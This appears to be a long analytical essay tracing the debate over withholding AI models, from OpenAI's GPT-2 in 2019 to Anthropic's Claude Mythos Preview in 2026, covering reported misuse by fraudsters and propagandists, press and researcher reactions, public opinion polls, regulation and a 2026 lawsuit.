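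A high rating shows that material spread, but is weak evidence that anyone believed it. A middling rating can be weaker evidence still. OpenAI gave Newstop Africa a 3 largely because the operation appeared to have partnerships with other organisations. OpenAI reported that by August 2025 Newstop Africa's main X account had 172 followers and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its most popular video had 63,300 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, an October 2026 review of the subject, DiResta (2026) concluded that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question.

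Fake posts have been the easiest of the four misuses to automate and, on the available evidence, the least rewarding. The person in Kenya told Claude to make each batch of tweets look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. Some tweets claimed that the opposition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. Anthropic concluded that the tweets had not reached any real people. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a Chinese campaign that tried to stir up existing worries about data centres in the United States, and found no evidence that the campaign had spread beyond its own activity.

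All of these cases are operations that developers caught and chose to report, so successful operations that used AI discreetly would be missing from the record. Developers also rate the results themselves, from outside, without surveying the people who saw the material.

### Impersonation, phishing and fraud

OpenAI ran no experiment on impersonation in 2019, but detailed cases of it have since been recorded. Members of the Iranian opposition network in the table cloned a real activist's Telegram account. They had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts never realised they weren't talking to him. The network also sent more than 30 of them an invented news headline. Kreps and McCain had tested whether strangers would believe a news story. Imitating a particular person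 to people who know him is harder, and Claude seems to have done it successfully.

Phishing has caused measurable losses. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents registered website addresses, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who had fallen for them. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine, and used one of its phishing platforms to steal mail records from at least eight. OpenAI had worried in 2019 about a model that would write phishing emails, but by 2026 models were running much of the operation, and writing the emails was a small part of it.

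Fraudsters have also used language models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a group, probably in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to young Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and passed each man on to human operators, who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages urging him to pay for a series of "tasks". The group's notes suggest that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI found similar misuse by a second group, which posed as law firms and the FBI's complaints centre and offered to recover money that people had already lost to other fraudsters.

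Nationally, that complaints centre, known as IC3, received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Losses from all online crime came to $20.877 billion, from more than a million complaints, so AI featured in roughly 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That was about 7% of all the money lost to investment fraud. Excluding investment fraud, AI's share of losses was about 2%.

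The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. The type of crime, rather than the use of AI, may explain the whole difference. Investment fraud tends to involve large sums, and it accounted for about 71% of AI-related losses, compared with 41% of losses overall.

The FBI thinks its count of AI-related crime may be too low, and the Cornell surveys suggest one reason why. If readers don't suspect that a machine wrote something, they will not mention AI when they complain about it. But a complaint that mentions AI does not show that the fraud depended on it. Romance fraud is far older than language models, and IC3 recorded $929 million in losses from confidence and romance schemes in 2025, counting those with and without AI. Estimating the marginal risk would require knowing how much the same criminals would have stolen using the tools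 they already had, which the FBI's totals do not show. The totals also cover every kind of AI and do not separate out language models.

Clark's verdict mostly holds for propaganda. Two operations have now reached a wide or at least sizable audience, but nobody has shown an effect on opinion. For fraud and espionage, his claim that the misuses were less significant than expected has become harder to defend. Hundreds of millions of dollars in reported losses and the stolen mail of eight organisations are real harm, even if some of it would have happened anyway. His point about timing has held up well, since the harm came six or seven years after the announcement and involved models far more capable than GPT-2.

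### Misuses that were not on the list

OpenAI listed only things a model would write, but several of the most useful tasks that models now perform for criminals and governments are not writing tasks.

The fake law firms used ChatGPT more for translating messages to and from their victims than for anything else. In 2019 OpenAI had listed translation as a benefit of language models, along with writing assistants and better speech recognition. Fraudsters and honest exporters need the same thing from a translator, so a developer would have had trouble withholding the harmful use without also withholding the legitimate one.

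Another recorded misuse is reading text for surveillance. Anthropic found that an Iranian unit had used Claude to go through hundreds of thousands of social media posts and choose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A Chinese intelligence unit responsible for religious affairs, which used to need many teams of analysts, now has a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Bostrom had touched on such uses in 2016, and OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 also did, but surveillance played little part in the argument about GPT-2, which was mostly about the text the model could produce.

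Clark's example, low-grade content made for money, is different because it needs no attacker. The people who produce it want advertising revenue or sales, and each item may be harmless. The 2019 list included spam, which is similar. By 2022 OpenAI was giving fully automated copywriting as an example of a use that helps the people who produce it but makes the information available to everyone else worse. Clark offered no measurement to support his claim that this was the most disruptive use so far, so the claim should be treated as an informed opinion. His example does show a gap in the case for withholding, because the people who made that case considered who might abuse a model but paid little attention to what ordinary customers would do with it in large numbers. The Kenyan tweets show how little can separate commercial content from deliberate abuse, since the same person used the same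 method, almost word for word, to promote shops.

### Why the forecasts went wrong

The best-supported explanation is that propagandists already had people who could write but lacked an audience. In February 2026 OpenAI compared posts that a Russian-linked network had generated in the same batch. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and OpenAI judged that the popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably the main reason for the difference. In the Indonesian romance fraud, paid advertisements seem to have provided the audience.

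This comparison is useful because the same people used the same model at the same time. But nobody assigned posts to accounts at random, so the popular accounts may also have received the better posts. A researcher could settle the point fairly cheaply by randomizing the assignment. The explanation also fits some misuses better than others. A propagandist needs many readers but few writers, because any number of people can read the same article. A romance fraudster has to write to every victim separately, often in a foreign language and for weeks. That is a lot of work, and a model that does the writing removes an obstacle. This would help explain why the evidence of harm is stronger for fraud than for propaganda, though it is an inference from a handful of cases.

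Clark's own explanation was that OpenAI had asked what an evil version of itself would do with GPT-2, when very few organisations, even intelligence agencies, had comparable skills. The forum monitoring fits this explanation, since the people who talked about misuse showed little understanding of machine learning. The report that OpenAI published in 2019, which Clark co-wrote, fits it less well because it discussed unskilled attackers at some length. Staff may have changed their thinking between February and November. Clark's claim about what the group had in mind can't be tested, and he presented it as a reflection on his own mistakes.

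The gap he described is closing. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that how sophisticated an attack looks no longer indicates who is behind it, because individuals now run campaigns that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. OpenAI's picture of the attacker was wrong for GPT-2 but may be more accurate for later models.

He also suggested that misuse grew when the technology became very easy to use. He observed that abuse of text models increased after ChatGPT and similar products appeared, just as abuse of image generators had increased after simple websites and apps became available. Solaiman and colleagues had predicted this, and Ovadya and Whittlestone made a similar point about synthetic faces. If he is right, OpenAI paid too much attention to the weights of GPT-2 and too little to who might build an app with them.

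ChatGPT was easier to use than GPT-2, and the timing suggests that this mattered, but ChatGPT also wrote far better and had millions more users. Separating these causes would require comparing two equally capable models, one with a simple app and one without. Clark's example of Stable Diffusion could support either ease of use or the release of weights as the cause, because people could build simple apps for it only after its weights were public.

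The records are also biased toward misuse of hosted models, because OpenAI and Anthropic can see misuse on their own servers, whereas nobody keeps count of what people do with models they have downloaded. One of OpenAI's cases from February 2026 offers some evidence of misuse outside those servers. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later reports, which ChatGPT helped to edit, suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. They described an effort that used at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and locally run AI models, many of them Chinese.

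## Reactions that were expected and reactions that came

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it hoped that other researchers would discuss when to publish, and it briefed journalists in advance. It also wrote that the public would have to become more sceptical of text online. But many researchers questioned OpenAI's motives, and headline writers presented its doubts as certainties. Public concern about AI rose sharply only years later, after the release of ChatGPT.

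### What researchers made of the decision

In February 2019 OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment that it hoped would "serve as a case study for more nuanced discussions" about releasing models and code. The next day Howard reported that academic language researchers had reacted negatively on the whole, though not unanimously. Some thought the model was nothing special and did not deserve press coverage, and some also thought OpenAI was withholding it only to attract attention. In 2024 Clark recalled three complaints: that the release was strange marketing for a trinket, that it went against academic norms and the "Open" in OpenAI's name, and that clueless young people were making claims about a world they didn't understand.

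People suspected marketing largely because of how OpenAI had announced the model. Matt Gardner, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out that journalists could see the large model early, under an embargo, while no researcher he knew of could. He concluded that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown the story up, according to The Next Web's roundup of reactions, *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*.

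Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had interned at OpenAI for several months, considered this charge more carefully than most. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, he agreed that OpenAI had sought coverage and that a non-profit could expect publicity to bring in donations. Outsiders could not know its main motive. Lowe believed OpenAI's explanation partly because he knew many of the people involved, a reason that most readers did not share. But he thought the questions OpenAI had raised needed answers even if it had raised them out of greed.

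Others complained that OpenAI had broken with custom. In The Gradient, Hugh Zhang argued that open code keeps researchers honest. He thought nobody would doubt OpenAI's results, because it had published so much good work, but a less scrupulous laboratory could follow its example and make claims that nobody could check.

Most accusations of naivety were made as jokes. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, asked whether people should stop making babies, since every new human could also generate fake news. In an essay carried by Zeus News, Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University mocked OpenAI's "puffy press release" and the reaction to it, writing that "the world promptly lost its mind." The sarcasm disappointed Lowe, who thought students would copy it before considering the problem for themselves.

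These complaints do not fit together very well, because researchers would not badly need a model that was nothing special. Different critics may have held the different views. Lowe's experience suggests that GPT-2 was a real advance. In late 2016 he had searched the output of his own dialogue system for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. He was shocked when he later read a whole GPT-2 story about unicorns that mostly held together. He granted that OpenAI had invented no new algorithm and had only made an existing kind of model much larger.

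OpenAI seems to have approached people in the wrong order. It wanted researchers to help write the rules, but many of them first heard of the problem through news coverage they found embarrassing. Clark spent the following days on Twitter asking them how to assess such risks, and OpenAI staff joined critics for an hour-long podcast. By August opinion had softened a little. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was "a useful experiment". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Neither was neutral, since OpenAI was a member of Eckersley's organisation and Etzioni's institute had released its own model, Grover, in stages.

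The expected discussion of norms came slowly. Lowe had proposed a workshop at a big conference and a safety checklist for authors. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and in 2021 it moved such questions into a checklist. GPT-2 deserves only part of the credit, because researchers were also worried about biased software already in use in courts, lending and hiring.

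### Who called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release"

OpenAI said in its announcement that it was withholding the model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Neither the announcement nor OpenAI's update that May contains the words "too dangerous".

Newspapers supplied the phrase "too dangerous to release" within hours. The Guardian seems to have used it first, in a headline of 14 February 2019 that reported the creators as saying the generator "may be too dangerous to release". Wired's headline the same day called it too dangerous to make public. The embargo ended for everyone at once, so the exact order hardly matters. The next day, The Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) dropped the "may be". Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be “too dangerous to release”* (2019) kept it but put the rest of the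 phrase in quotation marks, as though quoting somebody at OpenAI.

OpenAI later explained that it had not been completely sure the model was safe, and had not meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous. It had been more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2. The Next Web blamed both OpenAI and the press for the confusion. Half of OpenAI's email to journalists had been about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing models, which are separate stories. Most of the articles were quite thorough, but many more people read the headlines than the articles.

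I doubt any wording would have prevented this.

A developer that announces a model but refuses to release it suggests that the model is dangerous, and caveats later in the text will not change many readers' minds. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the headline "overwrought", even though she found GPT-2's text "astoundingly humanlike".

### Whether the alarm made later warnings less credible

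The Next Web predicted that coverage calling a harmless system too dangerous would do lasting harm by hurting research, destroying the media's credibility and distorting politicians' views. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Nvidia and Caltech, worried more about fake news about AI than about fake news written by AI. Such complaints reflected a fear that people would ignore the next warning if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

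People remembered that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI itself cited the decision in 2025 as a case of outsized caution. After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, reminded readers of GPT-2 and accused Anthropic of playing the media "like a fiddle". Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, quoted a writer at The Ringer who regarded "too dangerous to release to the public" as a familiar industry move. Mathew Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf and added that the company was also trying to sell shares.

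This is good evidence that critics use GPT-2 as an argument, but weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind. Marcus distrusted developers' claims in any case. In 2025 he told Nolan that OpenAI's post on safety felt like "marketing" and was a way to hype AGI, even though the post defended releasing models rather than withholding them. He still took some of the danger from Mythos seriously. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he wrote that "we were played", but also that the demonstration proved a need for better regulation. Governments did not ignore the later warnings. By mid-June 2026 federal authorities had suspended Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

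A researcher could test the forecast by reminding a randomly chosen half of a group of readers about GPT-2, then showing the whole group a new warning. Without such an experiment, nobody can tell how many people would have believed the warning about Mythos if OpenAI had not withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

Whether GPT-2 was a false alarm is also debatable. Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, wrote in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* that she knew of no safety researcher who had cried wolf over an earlier GPT model. OpenAI had hedged its warning, but headlines presented it as certain. The public has to judge by what reaches it, so a hedged warning can damage credibility as much as a rash one.

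Grace also argued that some false alarms are worth accepting. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, villagers should accept up to 99 false alarms to prevent one real attack. This holds only if they keep turning out. If each false alarm made them 5% less likely to respond to the next, then after 20 false alarms they would be about 36% (0.95²⁰) as likely to respond as at the start. A developer that expects to give many warnings therefore has to consider how quickly people stop listening, which nobody has measured for AI.

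### The argument that there would be no fire alarm

In his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that people would fail to react to AGI for fear of looking foolish, however good the warnings were.

Yudkowsky began with a psychology experiment from 1968. Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argued that each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody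 is embarrassed to leave.

He expected AGI to give off smoke but never to set off an alarm, for several reasons:

- Even the people closest to an invention can be badly wrong about its timing. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.
- The most advanced project determines when an invention arrives, and everyone outside it knows less than the people inside.
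- Researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels. Work at the frontier always feels hard, because tools that make a task easy also move the frontier.
- People can explain away any milestone. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, they learned mainly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought.

He had also asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that AI would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. This forecast seems to have held, since GPT-2 set a record in February 2019 with 70.7%. Most of the panel had just agreed that AGI was far off, but hardly any of them would make a confident prediction about the next two years.

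Yudkowsky concluded that there would never be a time "before the end" when everyone could see that it was acceptable to call AGI imminent and act on it. He allowed that the signs might become so blatant, very late, that people would dare to say AGI was ten or fifteen years away, but he expected others to disagree even then. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his advice that "you can either act despite that, or not act".

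Grace (2021) thought people usually respond to a risk gradually, as evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few brave people speak up early, and doubted that they wait for a single alarm. If she is right, the response depends less on one decisive event and more on people speaking up before it is comfortable.

### ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

ChatGPT came closer to a fire alarm for AGI than anything before it. In an essay, Yudkowsky had listed what sceptical researchers said would convince them AGI was near, including an AI that seemed pretty smart in conversation. A reader later asked under the essay whether ChatGPT was already AGI, since it did seem smart in conversation.

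In March 2023 Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself advanced chemistry, and warned, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Mitchell replied in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that the program doesn't decide anything and that its training text contained plenty of chemistry. She was right about how ChatGPT works. The exchange also matched Yudkowsky's prediction that one person would point to a possible warning sign and an expert would explain why it wasn't one.

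The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter in which it called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

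Both texts are recommendations, and neither predicts a catastrophe by any date. But they matter for Yudkowsky's forecast because he thought embarrassment was the main obstacle. After May 2023, a politician or student who worried about extinction could point to people building the technology who shared that worry. Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about this, and Grace's account fits better. A few people spoke early, more joined them, and the subject became respectable without any single event deciding it.

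He was more accurate about whether people would act. People could now say they were afraid, but they did not agree on how near the danger was or what to do about it, and developers kept training larger models. Nobody can yet judge the last part of his forecast, that agreement will come too late.

### The laws that followed

Governments responded unevenly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 on the safety of large models. In 2025 he signed a milder one that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report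 serious incidents.

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that Congress had still not regulated AI by November 2026, though Democrats who wanted regulation had just won control of it. Many of the fights in Washington were about whether states could pass their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That November a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked, and the White House temporarily put it on hold, according to an article carried by the National Education Policy Center.

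In 2024 Clark warned people who proposed licences and pauses that they did not realise how unpopular their ideas were. He was probably right about the technology industry, but surveys suggest the ideas were less unpopular with the general public.

### What Americans told pollsters

The best baseline is *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the Future of Humanity Institute. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, eight months before the GPT-2 announcement. Pew Research Center, Gallup and Reuters/Ipsos have since asked about similar subjects in different words.

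| Survey | Date | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | June 2018 | Do you support or oppose developing AI? | 41% support, 22% oppose |
| Zhang and Dafoe | June 2018 | Do AI and robots need careful management? | 82% agree |
| Pew | November 2021 | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 37% more concerned |
| Pew | December 2022 | The same | 38% more concerned |
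| Pew | August 2023 | The same | 52% more concerned |
| Pew | June 2025 | The same | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Gallup | Spring 2025 | Safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or faster development? | 80% prefer the rules |
| Reuters/Ipsos | August 2025 | Are you concerned about these effects? | 77% political chaos, 71% permanent job losses, 61% electricity use |

The gap between the first row and the later ones doesn't show that support has collapsed, because somebody can support the development of AI and still be more concerned than excited about it. Wording can also change answers a great deal, even among experts. Yudkowsky's essay mentions a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Those asked about tasks gave even odds that machines would do every one better than people within 44 years, while those asked about occupations gave even odds within 121 years.

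The two questions about control are easier to compare. In 2018, 82% of respondents endorsed careful management, and in 2025, 80% of Gallup's respondents supported safety rules even if they meant slower progress. The later question is harder to agree with because it includes a tradeoff, so support for caution looks at least as strong in 2025 as in 2018. It was already strong before OpenAI warned anybody about GPT-2.

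Pew asked the same question each time, so its figures are the best evidence of change. Concern barely changed between November 2021 and December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, then rose by 14 percentage points over the next eight months. This fits the idea that people react to products they can use. But the pause letter and the extinction statement also came out in that period, so Pew's figures cannot separate their effect from ChatGPT's. The series also began too late to show whether the GPT-2 announcement had any effect.

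The polls only partly support the claim that people worry more about AI's everyday effects than about catastrophe. Large majorities are concerned about jobs and electricity, but the greatest worry in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was political chaos, which is close to what OpenAI warned of in 2019. Many people also say they fear catastrophe when pollsters ask about it. In another Reuters/Ipsos poll, in May 2023, 61% said that AI could threaten civilisation, the same share that worried about its electricity use two years later. Even in 2018, 12% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents expected that machines able to do most work as well as people would be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction.

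### What people acted on

People's actions are better evidence for the claim than their answers to pollsters. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. In November 2025, Georgia voters replaced two members of the commission that sets electricity rates, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were a major issue. Parents sued chatbot companies, and the Tech Justice Law Project lists several such cases, including two against Character.AI, its founders and Google. In October 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots after families had blamed chatbots for teenagers' suicides.

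None of these people needed an opinion about AGI or had to wait for experts to agree, because a parent can see what a chatbot wrote to a child and a household can read its electricity bill. Yudkowsky had asked what would make it acceptable to worry about a machine that did not yet exist, but most of the people who organised were worried about existing machines.

People who argued over GPT-2 in 2019 assumed that the public would learn about dangerous models from developers, journalists or researchers. But people can't try a withheld model, so they have to decide whether to trust the company that describes it, whereas they could try ChatGPT and judge for themselves. Withholding a model therefore tends to reduce public pressure for safety as well as reducing misuse, which neither OpenAI nor its critics discussed in 2019.

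### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI division of SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models. The groups were the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the children's online safety group Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Swenson reported that the complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful acts by AI systems, as well as the companies' own statements that their technology might one day destroy humanity.

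Nonprofits are suing AI companies under California's unfair competition law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and having AI systems improve themselves. When the suit was announced, no court had ruled on it and no defendant had filed a response.

According to the complaint, no other industry is allowed to treat its own unsafe products as inevitable. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute made a similar comparison in 2025, when he told Nolan that OpenAI's gradual releases were "reckless experimenting on the public". But the suit goes much further than a demand to withhold models, because it would stop the companies from building new ones. That would also address the race between developers that had worried Alexander and Bostrom.

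The plaintiffs' distrust differs from that of the researchers who mocked OpenAI in 2019, who thought the company was exaggerating. Public Citizen believes the warnings but distrusts the companies that give them. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned in 2026 that there was a "limited window" to prepare for cyberattacks using AI, Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accused them of opposing the safeguards that would help.

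OpenAI's critics in 2019 feared that nobody would believe a developer's next warning, but the plaintiffs in San Francisco believe the warnings enough to use them as evidence. If the suit succeeds, or is even just expensive to defend, company lawyers will have a reason to advise executives to say less about their models' dangers.

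## Models withheld again in 2026

On 7 April, seven months before the San Francisco lawsuit, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). This general-purpose language model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic described in detail the damage the model could do and explained why it would not release it to the public. It instead gave the model to about 50 organisations to use for defence.

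Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* called the model the first major language model since GPT-2 whose developer had delayed general release for fear of disrupting society. Anthropic had also withheld the first Claude in 2022, but because it feared speeding up AI development. After GPT-2, the industry had settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

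### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, so a model that only finds flaws, as Anthropic's earlier models did, helps them a good deal. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those exploits into complete attacks.

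In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. They had both models try to exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript code on web pages. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws in a newer version. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

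Anthropic's figure of 181 is the number of successful attempts, not the number of different ways into a browser. Most of the successes relied on the same two flaws, and without them the model generally made only partial progress. Understanding AI pointed out that the test also covered only one of Firefox's layers of defence, so none of these exploits would have let a website take over a user's computer.

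Other tests support the general conclusion. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

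Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. A model that writes the whole exploit puts far more people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", where they can use a result but could not have produced it. Carlini and colleagues had not trained the model specifically to write exploits, and thought the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws, so Anthropic could not easily have removed one skill and kept the other.

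Anthropic could publish few details, because software makers had so far fixed less than 1% of the flaws. For some of the flaws it did not describe, it published hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from a document. A hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, but it will no longer match if anyone changes the text. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish each document once the disclosure process was over, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Security contractors hired by Anthropic checked 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

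Anthropic's evidence was much better than the hints that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had complained about in 2019, though outsiders still had to wait for most of it. Software makers could also use the delay to repair flaws before attackers got a similar model, which left fewer flaws to exploit. EFF's objection that nobody could use the delay to fix anything therefore did not apply.

### Partners, prices and conditions

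Anthropic began Project Glasswing with eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, NVIDIA, the security company CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model across all these organisations and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay five times the price of Opus 4.6.

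Glasswing resembled the restricted sharing that Brundage and colleagues had proposed in 2018, though Anthropic did not announce the random inspections they had wanted. The four institutions that worked with OpenAI on GPT-2 studied the danger, whereas Anthropic's partners were supposed to reduce it by repairing their own products. A hospital or small business outside the programme would benefit only after its suppliers had issued a fix and somebody had installed it.

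Two of the partners, Google and Microsoft, were also Anthropic's competitors. They could use the model only for security work.

Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output. It planned to test these safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. This plan was more specific than anything OpenAI had said in February 2019. However, Anthropic gave no date and did not say how well the safeguards had to work.

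### Thresholds that did not decide the matter

By 2026 Anthropic had formal thresholds of a kind nobody had in 2019. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, describes abilities that call for special precautions. One is the ability to significantly help a person with an ordinary science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Another is the ability to speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

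Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and then applied a corresponding level of protection. Under the version adopted in February 2026, the company still has to say which thresholds a model has crossed, but it puts more emphasis on an overall judgement of the risk.

Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new version of the policy, and Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low. In a footnote to the system card, the technical report on the model, Anthropic said that the policy was not the reason it decided against a general release. The system card reviews four risks under the policy, none of which is hacking: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developers' intentions, and automated research.

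Anthropic's most prominent decision to withhold a model fell outside the system it had built for judging catastrophic risk. A list of thresholds covers only the dangers its writers thought of, so a company needs some freedom to act on others. But if a policy does not require the company to withhold a model, it also allows the company to release it.

Thresholds are also getting harder to apply. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on many of Anthropic's most concrete tests, so the company had to rely on performance trends and its staff's impressions. Anthropic concluded that the model did not double the pace of AI research, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

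According to Understanding AI's summary of an appendix to the policy, if no other company has released a model with significant capabilities, Anthropic will delay releasing its own until it has a strong argument for going ahead or loses its lead. The second condition makes Anthropic's caution depend on what its rivals do. The Grover team reasoned the same way in 2019, as did Anthropic when it released Claude in 2023.

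### How people responded in April

Several programmers who maintain widely used software had noticed a change in AI-generated reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, told an interviewer that maintainers used to receive AI-written security reports that were obviously wrong. Then, he said, "something happened a month ago, and the world switched." Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on AI-generated reports. The Decoder collected these remarks as independent support for Anthropic. Neither man was trying to promote Mythos Preview, but their remarks are about AI tools in general, so they cannot confirm Anthropic's figures for the model.

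The developer Simon Willison supported the decision on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). He acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, but thought the caution was probably justified this time. He also wanted OpenAI to take part, since its GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding security flaws. If that reputation was deserved, paying customers could already get some of the capability Anthropic was withholding, and the added risk from Mythos Preview came mostly from its skill with exploits.

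Gary Marcus and other sceptics suspected a publicity campaign. Understanding AI thought Anthropic had made a credible case about the danger, but suggested two commercial reasons for withholding the model. One was a shortage of computing power. A leaked draft of the announcement had described the model as "very expensive for us to serve", and Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand, as its annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion in mid-February to $30 billion in early April. The other was that rivals learn from every release, as they did when they copied the main ideas of OpenAI's o1 within months.

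The phrase "too dangerous to release," which newspapers had introduced in their coverage of GPT-2, also returned. It appears in the titles of articles in The Decoder and Understanding AI, but not in Anthropic's announcement.

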